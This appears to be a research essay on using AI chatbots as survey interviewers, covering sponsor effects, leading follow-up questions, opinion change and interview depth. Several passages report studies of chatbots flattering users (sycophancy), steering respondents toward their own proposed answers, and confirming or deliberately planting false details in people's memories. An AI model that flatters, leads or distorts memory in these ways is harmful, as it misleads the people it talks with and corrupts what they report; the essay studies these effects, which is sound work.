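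The sponsor's influence is unknown. Only 15% of YouGov's respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so some people will not have wanted to talk to an AI company, and others may have been guarded. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant who builds software published his whole interview, which began "I'm an AI interviewer from Anthropic". He spoke frankly, without naming products, about a chatbot that had made a bad period of stress worse and about tools that ask too little of their users. The only AI product he named was Claude Code, which Anthropic makes and which he praised. He may have been tactful, or he may just like it. Anthropic also says it may combine answers from later interviews with aggregated data on how people use Claude, which could expose some inaccurate self-reports but could also make people more careful.

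To separate the effects of the interviewer, the sponsor and the choice of participants, researchers would recruit a general sample, including people who never use AI. They would randomly assign half to talk to an AI interviewer and half to answer the same open questions on a web form. Within each half, they would randomly assign some people to interviews sponsored by an AI company and the rest to interviews sponsored by a university. Both sponsors would have to be real, because people are entitled to know who gets their answers. The difference between chatbot and form answers under the same sponsor would show the interviewer's effect, and the difference between sponsors on the form would show the sponsor's effect. Comparing AI users with non-users would show how much the answers depend on who takes part. A further group could talk to another company's model, to test whether people speak more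 favourably about Claude when Claude is the interviewer. Testing for a five-point difference in the interviewer's effect between the two sponsors would take about 12,500 people, less than a sixth of the number Anthropic interviewed in December 2025.

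## Do an AI interviewer's follow-up questions lead respondents?

An AI interviewer has no face, name or accent, but it can still influence answers through its follow-up questions. Human interviewers ask follow-up questions too, and survey researchers argued about how much freedom to give them long before LLMs could conduct interviews. Advocates of standardised interviewing hold that interviewers who explain, rephrase or sum up may steer respondents, and that because each interviewer will do so differently, the answers will depend on who asked. According to *Quantitative conversations*, growing awareness of how much interviewers' behaviour matters has strengthened the preference for standardised interviewing, because standardisation keeps the researcher in control of the exchange.

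### The same words or the same meaning

*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) illustrates the dispute with a US government survey question about whether the respondent had more than one job last week. A respondent who babysits for several people wants to know whether that counts as one job or more. The survey's designers count it as one, but only a conversational interviewer may say so. Both techniques aim for comparable answers, standardised interviewing by keeping the wording the same for every respondent and conversational interviewing by keeping the meaning the same.

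Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, made an early case against fixed wording. They described the survey interview as relying on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. In everyday talk, people notice misunderstandings and clear them up, but a standardised interviewer has to leave them uncorrected. Respondents can then interpret the same question differently, and interviewer variance, which standardisers use to judge an interview, will not reveal this.

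Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, compared the two techniques in a laboratory. Professional telephone interviewers asked questions from three large government surveys. Respondents answered from fictional material, such as a shop receipt, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was whether someone had bought household furniture. This was easy to answer from a receipt for an end table but harder from a receipt for a floor lamp, because the official definition excludes lamps.

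In the easy cases, almost every answer was right with either technique. In the hard cases, 28% of answers were right in standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones, according to Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today’s and Tomorrow’s Surveys*. Schober and Conrad's abstract gives the gain as almost 60 percent, but it is almost 60 percentage points, and accuracy tripled. The conversational interviews also took longer, with a median of 11.5 minutes instead of 3.4.

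A conversational interviewer can explain a question without being asked and in his or her own words. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, trained further groups of interviewers to do only one of these or neither. In the hard cases, interviewers who only read out the official definition on request got 59% right answers, those who could paraphrase it on request got 55%, and those who volunteered the official wording got 66%. Only interviewers who could do both reached the 87%. Respondents asked for help in just 47% of the hard cases, presumably because many did not realise that they had misunderstood anything. The interviewers rarely misled them, since 411 of their 432 explanations were completely accurate.

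The benefit also appears outside the laboratory. Conrad and Schober had 20 interviewers question 227 people about their own housing and purchases twice, about a week apart. People changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11% when it was standardised. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) summarises that study and adds that 95% of the "yes" answers about purchases fitted the official definitions in the conversational interviews, against 57% in the standardised ones. Hubbard and colleagues then repeated the design with 490 people and included opinion questions, such as whether the country would have good times financially. Judged by how often answers changed, the technique worked as well for opinions as for facts. But a changed opinion is weaker evidence of improvement than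 a changed answer about a purchase, because there is no record, such as a receipt, to show that the new answer is better.

Advocates of standardised interviewing mainly feared that interviewers who could depart from the script would each push answers in their own direction. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?*, tested this in a national face-to-face survey by comparing intra-interviewer correlations under conversational and standardised interviewing. Conversational interviewing made answers more accurate. It raised the correlations only occasionally, and the slight increases did not cancel the gain in accuracy. A smaller drawback is wasted time. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018), in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, found that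 conversational interviewers explained things even to respondents who showed no sign of confusion.

This is good evidence for an AI interviewer that explains what counts as a drink. It is much weaker evidence about the AI interviewers in most published studies, which ask about the respondent's answer instead of explaining the question. The interviewers in these experiments worked from official definitions. No such definition exists for a man's reasons for wanting less immigration, so if an interviewer's follow-up changes his account of them, no one can tell whether it became more accurate.

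An interview recorded by Schober and colleagues shows how close explaining a question can come to steering the answer. They asked experienced Census Bureau interviewers to work as they normally did. One respondent, asked whether anyone in the household had a business, said that Harry had done gardening on the side since he retired. The interviewer asked whether he advertised in the telephone book, then suggested that it was "technically" not a business. The respondent said it was still work. "Okay, but not a business?" the interviewer replied, and the respondent said yes. When interviewers departed from the script like this, answers were much more accurate, with 79% correct in the hard cases, but only because the interviewers knew the definition they were steering towards.

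### When the chatbot offers its own reading

The NORC experiment by Barari, Sepulvado and colleagues tested follow-up questions that ask respondents to say more and ones that offer an interpretation. In July 2024 they randomly assigned 1,800 members of a commercial online panel, who knew they might be dealing with an AI, to one of three versions of a survey. The chatbot's model, SmartProbe, was already old by then. It was built on OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which was based on GPT-3 (2020). The questions were about the most important problem facing the country, the state of the economy, people's preferred news source and their occupation.

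The control group answered without any probes, mostly by choosing from lists. A second group typed their answers, and the chatbot could follow up once on each, with an elaboration probe to get more detail or a relevance probe if the answer seemed off topic. A third group also typed, but the chatbot sorted each answer into a category on the spot (live coding) and asked the respondent to confirm it. For occupation, the chatbot wrote "I recorded your occupation as being in the category of", named the category, and asked whether it was correct. Respondents who said no, or whose answers the chatbot could not place, picked a category from a list.

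In the second group, the chatbot followed up on at least 96% of answers to each question, so it had little chance to favour one kind of respondent over another. The probes raised the share of specific answers by about 50 percentage points on the two questions where the control group also typed, but they doubled the length of the chat to six minutes. The categories recorded in this group were still highly correlated with those in the confirmation group, so the probes do not seem to have moved people to different subjects.

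The confirmation probes are more troubling. Barari and colleagues checked whether respondents accepted the categories the chatbot proposed during the interview, and whether three human coders, who later worked on samples of 100 answers per question, would have chosen the same ones. The table shows how many categories passed each check.

| Question | Respondents said yes | Human coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
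| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well or badly | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Across the five questions, respondents accepted about 95% of the chatbot's proposals, while the coders accepted about 75%. If the coders were right, respondents accepted at least four in five of the wrong proposals. Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence. They also found that respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, though the coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of answers. The chatbot contributed to this gap by assigning categories to answers that fitted none.

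But the coders may sometimes have been wrong, because respondents know things about themselves that coders don't, such as which outlet they mean by "the news on my phone." This may explain part of the gap. Researchers should be able to measure acquiescence more directly by having the chatbot deliberately propose a wrong category to a few randomly chosen respondents and counting how many accept it.

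Suppose a chatbot asks a woman to name the country's most important problem, and she types "you can't live on what you earn here." She is thinking of her employer, who hasn't raised her pay in three years. The model has to choose a category, and text about the cost of living is usually associated with inflation, so it asks whether she meant inflation. She says yes, because prices are part of the problem, she has more questions to get through, and correcting a computer over one word seems fussy. The data file now records that she is worried about inflation and that she confirmed this herself, although the model introduced the word.

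A human coder who read her answer a week later might have made the same mistake, but a second coder could have caught it. With an AI interviewer, the researcher still has the original text but little reason to reread it, because the respondent seems to have settled the matter. The errors also push the results in one direction. If 10% of the public is most worried about wages, the model misreads half of those answers as inflation, and four in five of those respondents go along with it, then inflation gains four points and wages lose four. That is about the margin of error for a survey of 600 people, but the next survey will contain the same error.

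Two findings make this problem less serious. Respondents who rejected the chatbot's category often chose a closely related one, so its guesses were seldom far off. The categories also ranked similarly in the confirmation group and the other groups, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88, although shifts of several points like the one above can leave a ranking largely unchanged. Newer models would probably propose fewer wrong categories, but because their guesses would be better, respondents may find the wrong ones harder to reject.

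Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no confirmation probe with a list that has the chatbot's category selected by default. People tend to leave defaults alone, so a list with nothing selected would be less likely to lead them. Geiecke and Jaravel's ban on suggested answers would rule out confirmation probes altogether.

### Models that agree

Respondents can tend to agree with a chatbot, and chatbots also tend to agree with or flatter the people they talk to, which is called sycophancy. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In an interview, the two tendencies could reinforce each other. If a respondent hints at a view, the model may word its next question to suit that view, and the respondent may then find it easy to go along with the question.

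In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. It also flattered more than it criticised in all 30 tasks. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

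The chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot's facts and counter-arguments, and corrected for its tendency to take their side.

Interviews have the same slant but lack much of what offset it. A good interviewer offers no facts or counter-arguments, so the respondent learns nothing that would counter the slant. People may also be slower to discount a question than a piece of advice, because a question does not look like an opinion. An interviewer that favours whatever supports the respondent's first remark will ask a man who wants less immigration for more reasons, and will rarely ask what he would miss if immigration fell. He will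 then appear more one-sided in the transcript than he is, even if the interview doesn't change his opinion.

On the other hand, participants in that experiment were getting advice, and the 29-point figure may be too high for a model strictly instructed to stay neutral. A prompt asking for more sycophancy raised the gap from 29 points to 59, so a prompt against it would presumably lower the gap, though by how much is unknown. Austin and colleagues found few openly biasing questions in their interview transcripts, but they looked for faults in each question separately. An interviewer could pass that check with well-worded questions and still ask twice as many friendly questions as awkward ones.

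Praise can also lead respondents by signalling which kind of answer the interviewer likes, as in "That's a really thoughtful point". Strict standardisation allows only neutral feedback such as "Thank you", but Conrad and Schober report that most of twelve academic survey organisations let their interviewers say things like "Good job". Giving the same praise after every answer does little harm to comparisons, but an LLM writes a new acknowledgement each time, based on the answer. It might call a balanced view of immigration thoughtful and reply to a harsh one with "I see". Researchers could check for this by comparing the acknowledgements that follow opposite opinions, or avoid it by having the software use the same few words after every answer.

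### Four kinds of probe

Leading can also happen in a paraphrase. Most of the systems described so far ask the model to build each question on the respondent's last answer, which usually means restating it, and a restatement can contain more than the respondent said. Jacobsen and colleagues compared four kinds of probe that an interviewer might choose from, and illustrated them with an imaginary participant who says that technology can do a lot of good but can also be stressful:

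- A descriptive probe asks what the participant was doing when they felt stressed.
- An idiographic probe asks for a recent example of a time when they experienced this.
- A clarifying probe asks what "stressful" means to them.
- An explanatory probe asks why they believe that technology can be stressful.

The participant said that technology can be stressful, but not that they had felt stressed, so the descriptive and idiographic examples both assume an experience they hadn't mentioned. All four probes also leave out the good that technology does. That made sense in a study about stress, and the researchers had given the chatbot a summary of that topic to draw on. In a study of opinions about technology, the same omission would make the public look more negative about technology than it is. The clarifying probe adds the least because it repeats the participant's own word.

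Sixteen people talked to the chatbot for each kind of probe, so the study could detect only large differences. The researchers scored the 1,287 replies for how informative, relevant, specific and clear they were. Idiographic probes did best overall and drew more relevant and more specific replies than explanatory ones. Participants rated the explanatory chatbot more repetitive than the clarifying one, at 6.3 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

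These scores don't measure whether a probe led the respondent. If a respondent accepts the chatbot's assumption and builds a detailed story on it, the answer will score well for relevance and specificity. Asking about a particular occasion may still be safer than asking why, since most people can come up with a plausible reason on the spot more easily than they can invent an event.

Participants' impressions are of limited help in judging whether follow-up questions are leading. One told Jacobsen and colleagues that the questions were open-ended and "not leading me in any way". Another thought that the chatbot focused the discussion but could limit what people said, especially when it asked about situations that did not apply to them. Leading questions work best on people who do not notice them, so the second comment is more informative than the first.

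Some participants felt they had nothing relevant to say, so the chatbot asked them to imagine how other people might find relief from technological stress, and some then offered suggestions. Jacobsen and colleagues count this as an advantage over an ordinary text box, which would have let participants move on. It is an advantage for designers looking for ideas, but in a survey of how many people have a view on the subject, it replaces the answer the survey needs, "nothing to add", with a prompted suggestion.

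## Does the interview change the opinions and memories it records?

A leading question distorts the answer it gets, but an interview can also change what people think or remember afterwards, which affects their answers even to neutral questions asked later. Survey researchers call this effect of measurement reactivity. They were studying it long before chatbots, for instance in Bridge, Reeder and colleagues' *Interviewing Changes Attitudes—Sometimes* (1977). An AI interview has more opportunity to cause reactivity than a questionnaire does, because respondents spend several minutes explaining their views on a subject such as immigration instead of a few seconds ticking a box.

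### Five versions of one survey

The most direct evidence comes from the December 2024 experiment by Austin and colleagues, most of them political scientists at Ohio State University and the University of Houston. They recruited 2,243 Americans through CloudResearch's online panel and asked about two policies. One question asked how far people agreed that undocumented immigrants who meet "certain requirements" should have a legal way to remain, and the other asked whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. Both had seven answer options. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions:

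- the two closed questions and nothing more
- each closed question, then a fixed request to explain the answer
- each closed question, then an AI interview about the answer
- an AI interview on each policy, then the closed question
- the AI interviews alone

Near the end of the survey, after questions about politics and personality, everyone answered the closed questions again.

The paper does not name the model that conducted the interviews. The model was instructed to ask at most three follow-up questions and to avoid leading ones, but also to find out how strongly people held their opinion and whether they were open to counter-arguments. It is hard to ask people whether they are open to counter-arguments without bringing one to mind. In one printed transcript, the chatbot twice asked a respondent who strongly opposed legal status about possible exceptions. "I do not recall China offering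 me an exception," the respondent answered, and later complained that the robot seemed to want immigrants to break the law. The chatbot also asked supporters of tariffs about possible drawbacks. Pollsters sometimes present counter-arguments on purpose to see how many people will switch sides.

People the AI interviewed before they saw the closed question on immigration favoured legal status more than people in the three groups that answered it first, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). This shift is about 0.18 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.14 by which a typical human interviewer would shift answers if the intra-interviewer correlation were 0.02. There was no such shift on tariffs.

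The wording of the immigration question may explain the difference. The question leaves "certain requirements" undefined, and the chatbot often asked people which requirements they had in mind. Someone who has just listed a clean criminal record and a steady job may then read the phrase as meaning that list, and agree more readily without having changed their mind about immigration. The tariff question has no undefined requirements. Austin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an experiment could do so by spelling out the requirements in the question. They also introduced the closed questions in this version with "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through", which invites a more considered answer, but that wording came before the tariff question too.

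The tariff result is also somewhat weaker evidence. Only 84% of the people interviewed before the closed questions finished both policies, compared with 97% of those who got only closed questions, and all the losses were on tariffs. Austin and colleagues blame a "next" button that appeared before some people had finished talking to the chatbot. If so, the people who left probably typed slowly or wrote a lot, and their views on tariffs might differ from everyone else's.

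When the interview came after the closed question, the researchers could compare each person's first answer with the one at the end of the survey. They counted how many people had changed their answer by at least one step. They also measured each answer's distance from the middle of the scale, from zero to three steps, and checked whether it had grown. The table gives the differences from the group that answered only closed questions.

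| | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| More people changed their answer, after the fixed "why" question | 6 points | 3 points |
| More people changed their answer, after the AI interview | 13 points | 8 points |
| Answers moved away from the middle, after the fixed "why" question | 0.057 steps | 0.024 steps |
| Answers moved away from the middle, after the AI interview | 0.064 steps | 0.045 steps |

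The movement towards the extremes is so small that hardly any reader of the survey's results would notice it. A figure of 0.064 is equivalent to about six more people in every hundred moving a step outwards than moving a step inwards. The rise in changed answers is more substantial, because a researcher who used the second answer instead of the first would record a different response from an additional one person in eight.

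### The AI or the request for reasons

On immigration, the AI and the fixed question had nearly the same effect on the extremity of people's opinions, 0.064 and 0.057. The AI's effect was statistically distinguishable from zero and the fixed question's narrowly was not, but this is very little evidence that the two effects differ. Detecting a difference half the size of the AI's effect would take roughly 3,000 people in each group, and the study had about 460. A press summary, IDEA at The Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), gives the AI's two figures for extremity and omits those for the fixed question, so a reader would conclude that the AI itself polarised people.

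The AI interview changed about twice as many answers as the fixed question did, and Austin and colleagues conclude that it unsettles answers more. Combining the two measures, and assuming every change was a single step, suggests that nearly all the additional changes after the fixed question on immigration went towards the extremes. The AI interview produced about seven more changes per hundred people than the fixed question, split almost equally between moves towards the extremes and moves towards the middle. This could mean that being asked for reasons pushes a few people towards the extremes, and that a longer conversation makes others reconsider in either direction. The estimates are too rough to establish this, and the pattern is less clear on tariffs.

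Even the difference in changed answers may come from the amount of questioning and have little to do with AI. The fixed group got one request per policy and the AI group usually got about three, so the AI group wrote more than twice as many words. A fair comparison would need a group that answered three fixed follow-up questions and another that answered a human interviewer.

In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (2025), Jack Blumenau, a political scientist at University College London, tested whether giving reasons changes people's political views when there is no interviewer. In January 2022, 3,010 British adults gave their positions on four of six issues, including the top rate of income tax, zero-hours contracts and transgender rights. Before answering, half had to write down as many reasons for their view as they could. The typical person in that half spent 69 seconds on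 an issue before choosing an answer, compared with 6 seconds in the other half. On average, giving reasons made no difference to how far apart people's positions were, or to whether they leaned left or right. Blumenau got the same result when he repeated the survey in May and June, including with 1,438 new people.

The effects varied by issue. Giving reasons seemed to spread opinions out a little on unemployment support and bring them closer together on the tax rate. Blumenau used six issues because a result on any one of them could be specific to that issue. The same caution applies to the 0.35 shift on immigration, which is one of only two results.

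His experiment and the one by Austin and colleagues also differ in when respondents gave their reasons. Blumenau's respondents wrote theirs before choosing an answer, while the respondents who became slightly more extreme had already chosen one and then had to defend it. People may look harder for reasons that support an answer once they have chosen it. Blumenau's null result is therefore better evidence about interviews that come before the closed question than about those that follow it.

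A persuasion study by Argyle and colleagues (2025) also gives no support to the idea that talking to a chatbot has a special power over opinions. LLMs tried to change people's minds, and messages that got people to elaborate through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The comparison is loose because an interviewer is not trying to persuade anyone.

CloudResearch, where Austin's co-author Leib Litman works, supplied both the respondents and the interviewing platform. His position is more relevant to the reassuring findings, such as the rarity of biased questions. It is no reason to doubt the finding that the interviews changed opinions, because a company has little to gain from evidence that its product does so. Austin and colleagues wrote the paper as a preliminary draft for a 2025 conference, and Ohio State still listed it as a working paper in early 2026.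 No replication seems to have appeared.

### The first answer or the considered one

A man who wants less immigration might tick "disagree" at the start of a survey and "strongly disagree" after an interview. Researchers disagree about which answer is his real opinion, and therefore about whether the interview introduced an error.

The case for the first answer is that a poll uses a sample of, say, 1,000 people to represent millions who were not interviewed. If the interview changes the opinions of the 1,000, they no longer resemble the rest, even if they have become more thoughtful. The problem is clearest among people who have no opinion. Among respondents in Austin and colleagues' experiment who were neutral on tariffs, those who got the fixed question were more likely to write that they did not know enough to say, while those interviewed by the AI gave more definite positions. Those positions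 might interest a campaign manager, but "I don't know" was better data for estimating public opinion.

Supporters of the considered answer reply that an opinion produced in six seconds is not worth much, and that governments should want to know what people would think after giving a subject some attention. The political scientist James Fishkin based the deliberative poll on this idea. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts with competing views, and then survey them again. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that much of the value of deliberation comes from each person's own thinking, which he called "deliberation within". If he is right, a good interviewer could prompt some of this thinking without a group.

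Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject the choice. They argue that most people are in conflict with themselves on most political issues and have no ready-made opinion as specific as a survey question demands, only the considerations that come to mind when someone asks. Blumenau writes this as a formula. If a person averages J considerations, drawn at random from a store whose variance is σ², then

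variance of the answer = σ² / J

An answer that averages four considerations thus has a quarter of the variance of an answer based on one. On this account, the closest thing to a true attitude is the average of all the considerations a person holds, and an interview that brings more of them to mind should produce answers closer to that average. It should also make answers less extreme, since the average of many mixed considerations is seldom at the end of a scale.

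Before collecting data, Austin and colleagues also predicted that people who had thought through their reasons would probably give steadier answers, and that discussing counter-arguments would make positions more moderate. After reading more of the literature, they rewrote the question about extremity to allow for polarisation. The changed answers fit Zaller and Feldman's theory well enough, since a second answer based on more considerations should often differ from the first, but the drift towards more extreme positions does not.

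The formula assumes that considerations come to mind at random. That assumption fails if a respondent who has ticked "disagree" searches their memory mainly for reasons to disagree, or if the interviewer follows up mostly on what the respondent has already said. Some psychologists go further and hold that reasons rarely cause political opinions. People react quickly and emotionally, then find reasons to justify the reaction. On that view, the considered answer is only the first answer with reasons added to defend it, and more interviewing produces more of those reasons. Blumenau thinks his results fit this account better than Zaller's, although he adds that people might simply recall the same considerations every time.

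Zaller and Feldman's own test gave their argument little support. In 1987 they asked some of their 450 American respondents to stop and think about an issue before answering. Thinking first made opinions on different issues more consistent with each other only among people who knew a lot about politics, and answers were, if anything, slightly less stable over time. In Blumenau's far larger sample, respondents' spring answers matched their January answers equally well whether or not they had given reasons. If reflection uncovered an underlying attitude, one would expect the considered answers to last longer.

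Researchers could apply a similar check to AI interviews by asking the closed question before the interview, after it, and again a month later without another interview. If the third answer is closer to the first, the interview's effect was temporary. If it is closer to the second, the interview either helped people find their view or changed it, and it would still be hard to tell which. A month is a reasonable gap because *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes persuasive conversations with an AI that left people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days. In Austin and colleagues' experiment, people gave their second answer only minutes after the interview.

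*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls as a benchmark for how conversations with AI change opinions. In the study, 4,088 people discussed some of 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls with one of six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A control group chatted with the same models about travel. The policy chats tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, and the control chats did not. Group deliberation had narrowed the spread of opinion, but the policy chats widened it slightly, by about 0.1 on an eleven-point scale, which was not clearly more than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls and stayed the same in the policy chats.

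These chatbots were discussion partners and could supply facts and arguments, which an interviewer should not do. The resemblance to deliberative polls may well come from that information, so an interviewer who only asks questions may not lead people to their considered opinion. In both the chats and the interviews, nobody disagrees with the person speaking. A polite chatbot asks for another example, whereas in a group the person would also hear from neighbours who see the issue differently.

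The first answer suits a forecast or a trend, and asking the closed question before the interview keeps the interview from changing it. The more considered answer people give after the interview suits a study of how they reason, or of what they might come to accept after a public debate. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* traces the difficulty to the term "public opinion", which covers both the beliefs people hold and the answers researchers draw out of them. A report that presents a percentage measured after an AI interview as "what the public thinks" confuses the two.

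### False memories

Researchers can show people an event and check their memories against it, but they have no comparable way to check a person's opinion of, say, tariffs. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has run such memory experiments since the 1970s and found that the wording of a question can change what witnesses later report having seen. In 2024, she and a group at the MIT Media Lab ran this kind of experiment with chatbots.

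Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime. Participants then answered questions from a form, a chatbot with a fixed script, or an LLM chatbot, while a control group skipped this questioning. Five of the questions were deliberately misleading. One mentioned the car the robbers had arrived in, although they had come on foot. When a participant went along with a false detail, the LLM chatbot confirmed it and elaborated on it.

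The LLM chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as the form. Participants accepted about 36% of the false details it offered. A week later they had as many false memories as before and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. The ratios imply that the form alone nearly doubled the number of false memories compared with the control, so the chatbot's effect came partly from the misleading wording and partly from its replies.

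These figures are best read as an upper bound for research interviews, because a research interviewer is not told to plant false details or confirm mistakes, and most prompts forbid suggestions of any kind. But an AI interviewer can still plant a false detail by accident if it restates an answer and adds something the respondent did not say. Suppose it does this on one question in fifty in a thirty-question interview. If people accepted the additions as often as they did in the experiment, about one interview in five would contain a false detail that the respondent now believed. Acceptance would probably be lower without the chatbot's confirmation, and lower still for important events in people's own lives, though a dull event from ten years ago might be as easy to distort as a stranger's robbery.

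The group's later work also misled participants on purpose. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) was an experiment with 180 people on malicious chatbots that slip false information into a conversation. Misleading summaries caused some false memories, and misleading conversations caused significantly more. The MIT Media Lab concludes from its studies that AI has "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The studies show that a chatbot can distort memory when someone designs it to, which is a good reason to keep careless ones away from witnesses, but they do not measure the effect of a neutral interviewer.

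A small change to the witness experiment would test whether a standard AI research interview alters memory. After watching the video, some people would talk to an AI interviewer with a standard research prompt, others would answer the same open question in a text box, and a third group would do neither. A week later, all of them would take the same memory test. The interview might improve their scores, since recalling an event in detail can strengthen memory of it. The researchers would also have to count the details that each respondent first heard from the chatbot, because a good average score could obscure a few confident errors.

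## Can an AI interviewer match the depth of a human one?

An interview can avoid changing a person's opinions and memories and still teach the researcher very little. Suppose a researcher asks two men why they want less immigration. One types three paragraphs about wages, housing and crime that he could have taken from a newspaper. The other writes, "Since my daughter moved away, I don't know anyone on this street." The long answer is relevant, clear and detailed, but many qualitative researchers would prefer the short one because it hints at where the opinion comes from and what to ask next.

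### How researchers judge an interview

In *Qualitative Literacy* (2022), the textbook behind Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt, Mario Small and Jessica Calarco tried to write down what experienced fieldworkers look for. They start with exposure, the time a researcher spends with participants, which they consider necessary but not sufficient. Four more of their criteria apply to interviews:

- Cognitive empathy: the researcher understands how participants see the world and themselves, including why they hold their views.
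- Palpability: the material consists of concrete events and experiences rather than generalisations.
- Follow-up: the researcher pursues questions that came up during the research itself.
- Self-awareness: the researcher understands how his or her own identity affects what people say.

Interviewers also try to build rapport, because people give fuller and more candid accounts to someone they trust. Not everyone accepts this way of judging interviews. The sociologist Iddo Tavory has disputed the list, and when Small and Calarco asked social scientists how they would tell sound qualitative work from unsound work, many said they did not know.

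Researchers who build survey chatbots usually score each answer for relevance, clarity, specificity and informativeness, which are simpler to measure than depth. This scheme comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for effective communication. The informativeness score is the sum of each word's rarity, so longer answers nearly always score higher.

*Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* shows that interview answers can be relevant and clear but still lack reasons or examples. In the study, 399 employees of a large technology company each discussed the values that AI systems should follow with one of three chatbots. The simplest always followed up with "can you elaborate?" and "can you provide an example". The other two used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write follow-ups based on the person's answers, and one of them also offered a closing summary for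 the person to correct. Two researchers scored a sample of 39 conversations. Across the three chatbots, 87% of the exchanges were fully relevant and 82% were clear, but only 32% revealed why the person held a view and 22% contained a concrete example to support it.

The tailored questions did not clearly improve any of these scores, and people wrote about as many words without them. They did make the conversation more pleasant, with satisfaction averaging 6.7 and 7.1 on an eleven-point scale for the two LLM chatbots, compared with 5.2 for the fixed questions.

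One employee told the chatbot that AI must not cause emotional harm. Asked for an example, the employee described a suicidal teenager looking for help and an overweight person whom the AI should not call fat. The answers scored well for specificity, but the researchers still did not know why the subject mattered to this employee. The chatbot had asked what steps "should be taken" and what counts as harm, but never about the employee's own experience.

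The study had no human interviewers, so it can't show that a person would have done better. The subject was also abstract, and many employees may have had no experience of it to describe. The study does show that a chatbot can score well on relevance and clarity while getting shallow answers. The researchers also had GPT-4 do the scoring. Its agreement with the human scorers on cognitive empathy was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They suspect that a model that can't recognise an understanding of someone's motives will also struggle to write questions that bring it out.

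### Students interviewing students

Wuttke and colleagues published a direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews in 2025, before their study of migration attitudes. Guven and colleagues later ran a larger experiment, which they call the first such comparison in its October 2026 version. In the 2025 study, students in an online seminar on survey methods drew roles at random. Some interviewed a classmate about politics and democracy, and others answered the same questions from GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) while a classmate watched for technical problems. The seminar produced six human-led and five AI-led interviews.

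Answers to the AI were longer, averaging 52 words against 33, but research assistants rated them less specific (3.1 against 3.6) and less engaged (2.6 against 3.2). The students found the AI interview less interesting, perhaps because the audio recording kept failing. There were only eleven interviews, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

The assistants counted 72 breaches of the interviewing guidelines per AI interview and 64 per human interview, but the kinds of breach differed. The student interviewers rarely restated an answer to check that they had understood it, and they were more likely to suggest answers. The AI was more likely to praise answers ("Your definition of politics is quite insightful"). It also accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on surprising or unclear answers, although it had followed up properly in pre-tests. That failure matters most for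 depth, because researchers often can't plan for surprising answers.

Guven and colleagues analysed interviews with 41 university students about a time they got help with their studies and a time they needed help but did not ask. They randomly assigned students to an AI interviewer or to one of two people with some training or experience in qualitative interviewing. All the students typed into the same chat window and knew whether their interviewer was human. The AI interviewer used OpenHermes 2.5, the small open model described earlier.

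| Average per interview, unless stated | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| Median duration in minutes | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Questions skipped, all interviews | 22 | 0 |

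The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time because it wrote its questions much faster. The human interviewers spent roughly nine minutes of each interview reading and typing, which they would not have needed to do in a spoken conversation. The researchers' guide also capped the number of questions at 44, and seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that limit.

Specificity is a better measure of depth here than relevance, because almost every answer got the top mark for relevance. Guven and colleagues do not claim that human and AI interviewers were equal on specificity. Their results are compatible with anything from a human advantage of 0.7 points to an AI advantage of 0.4.

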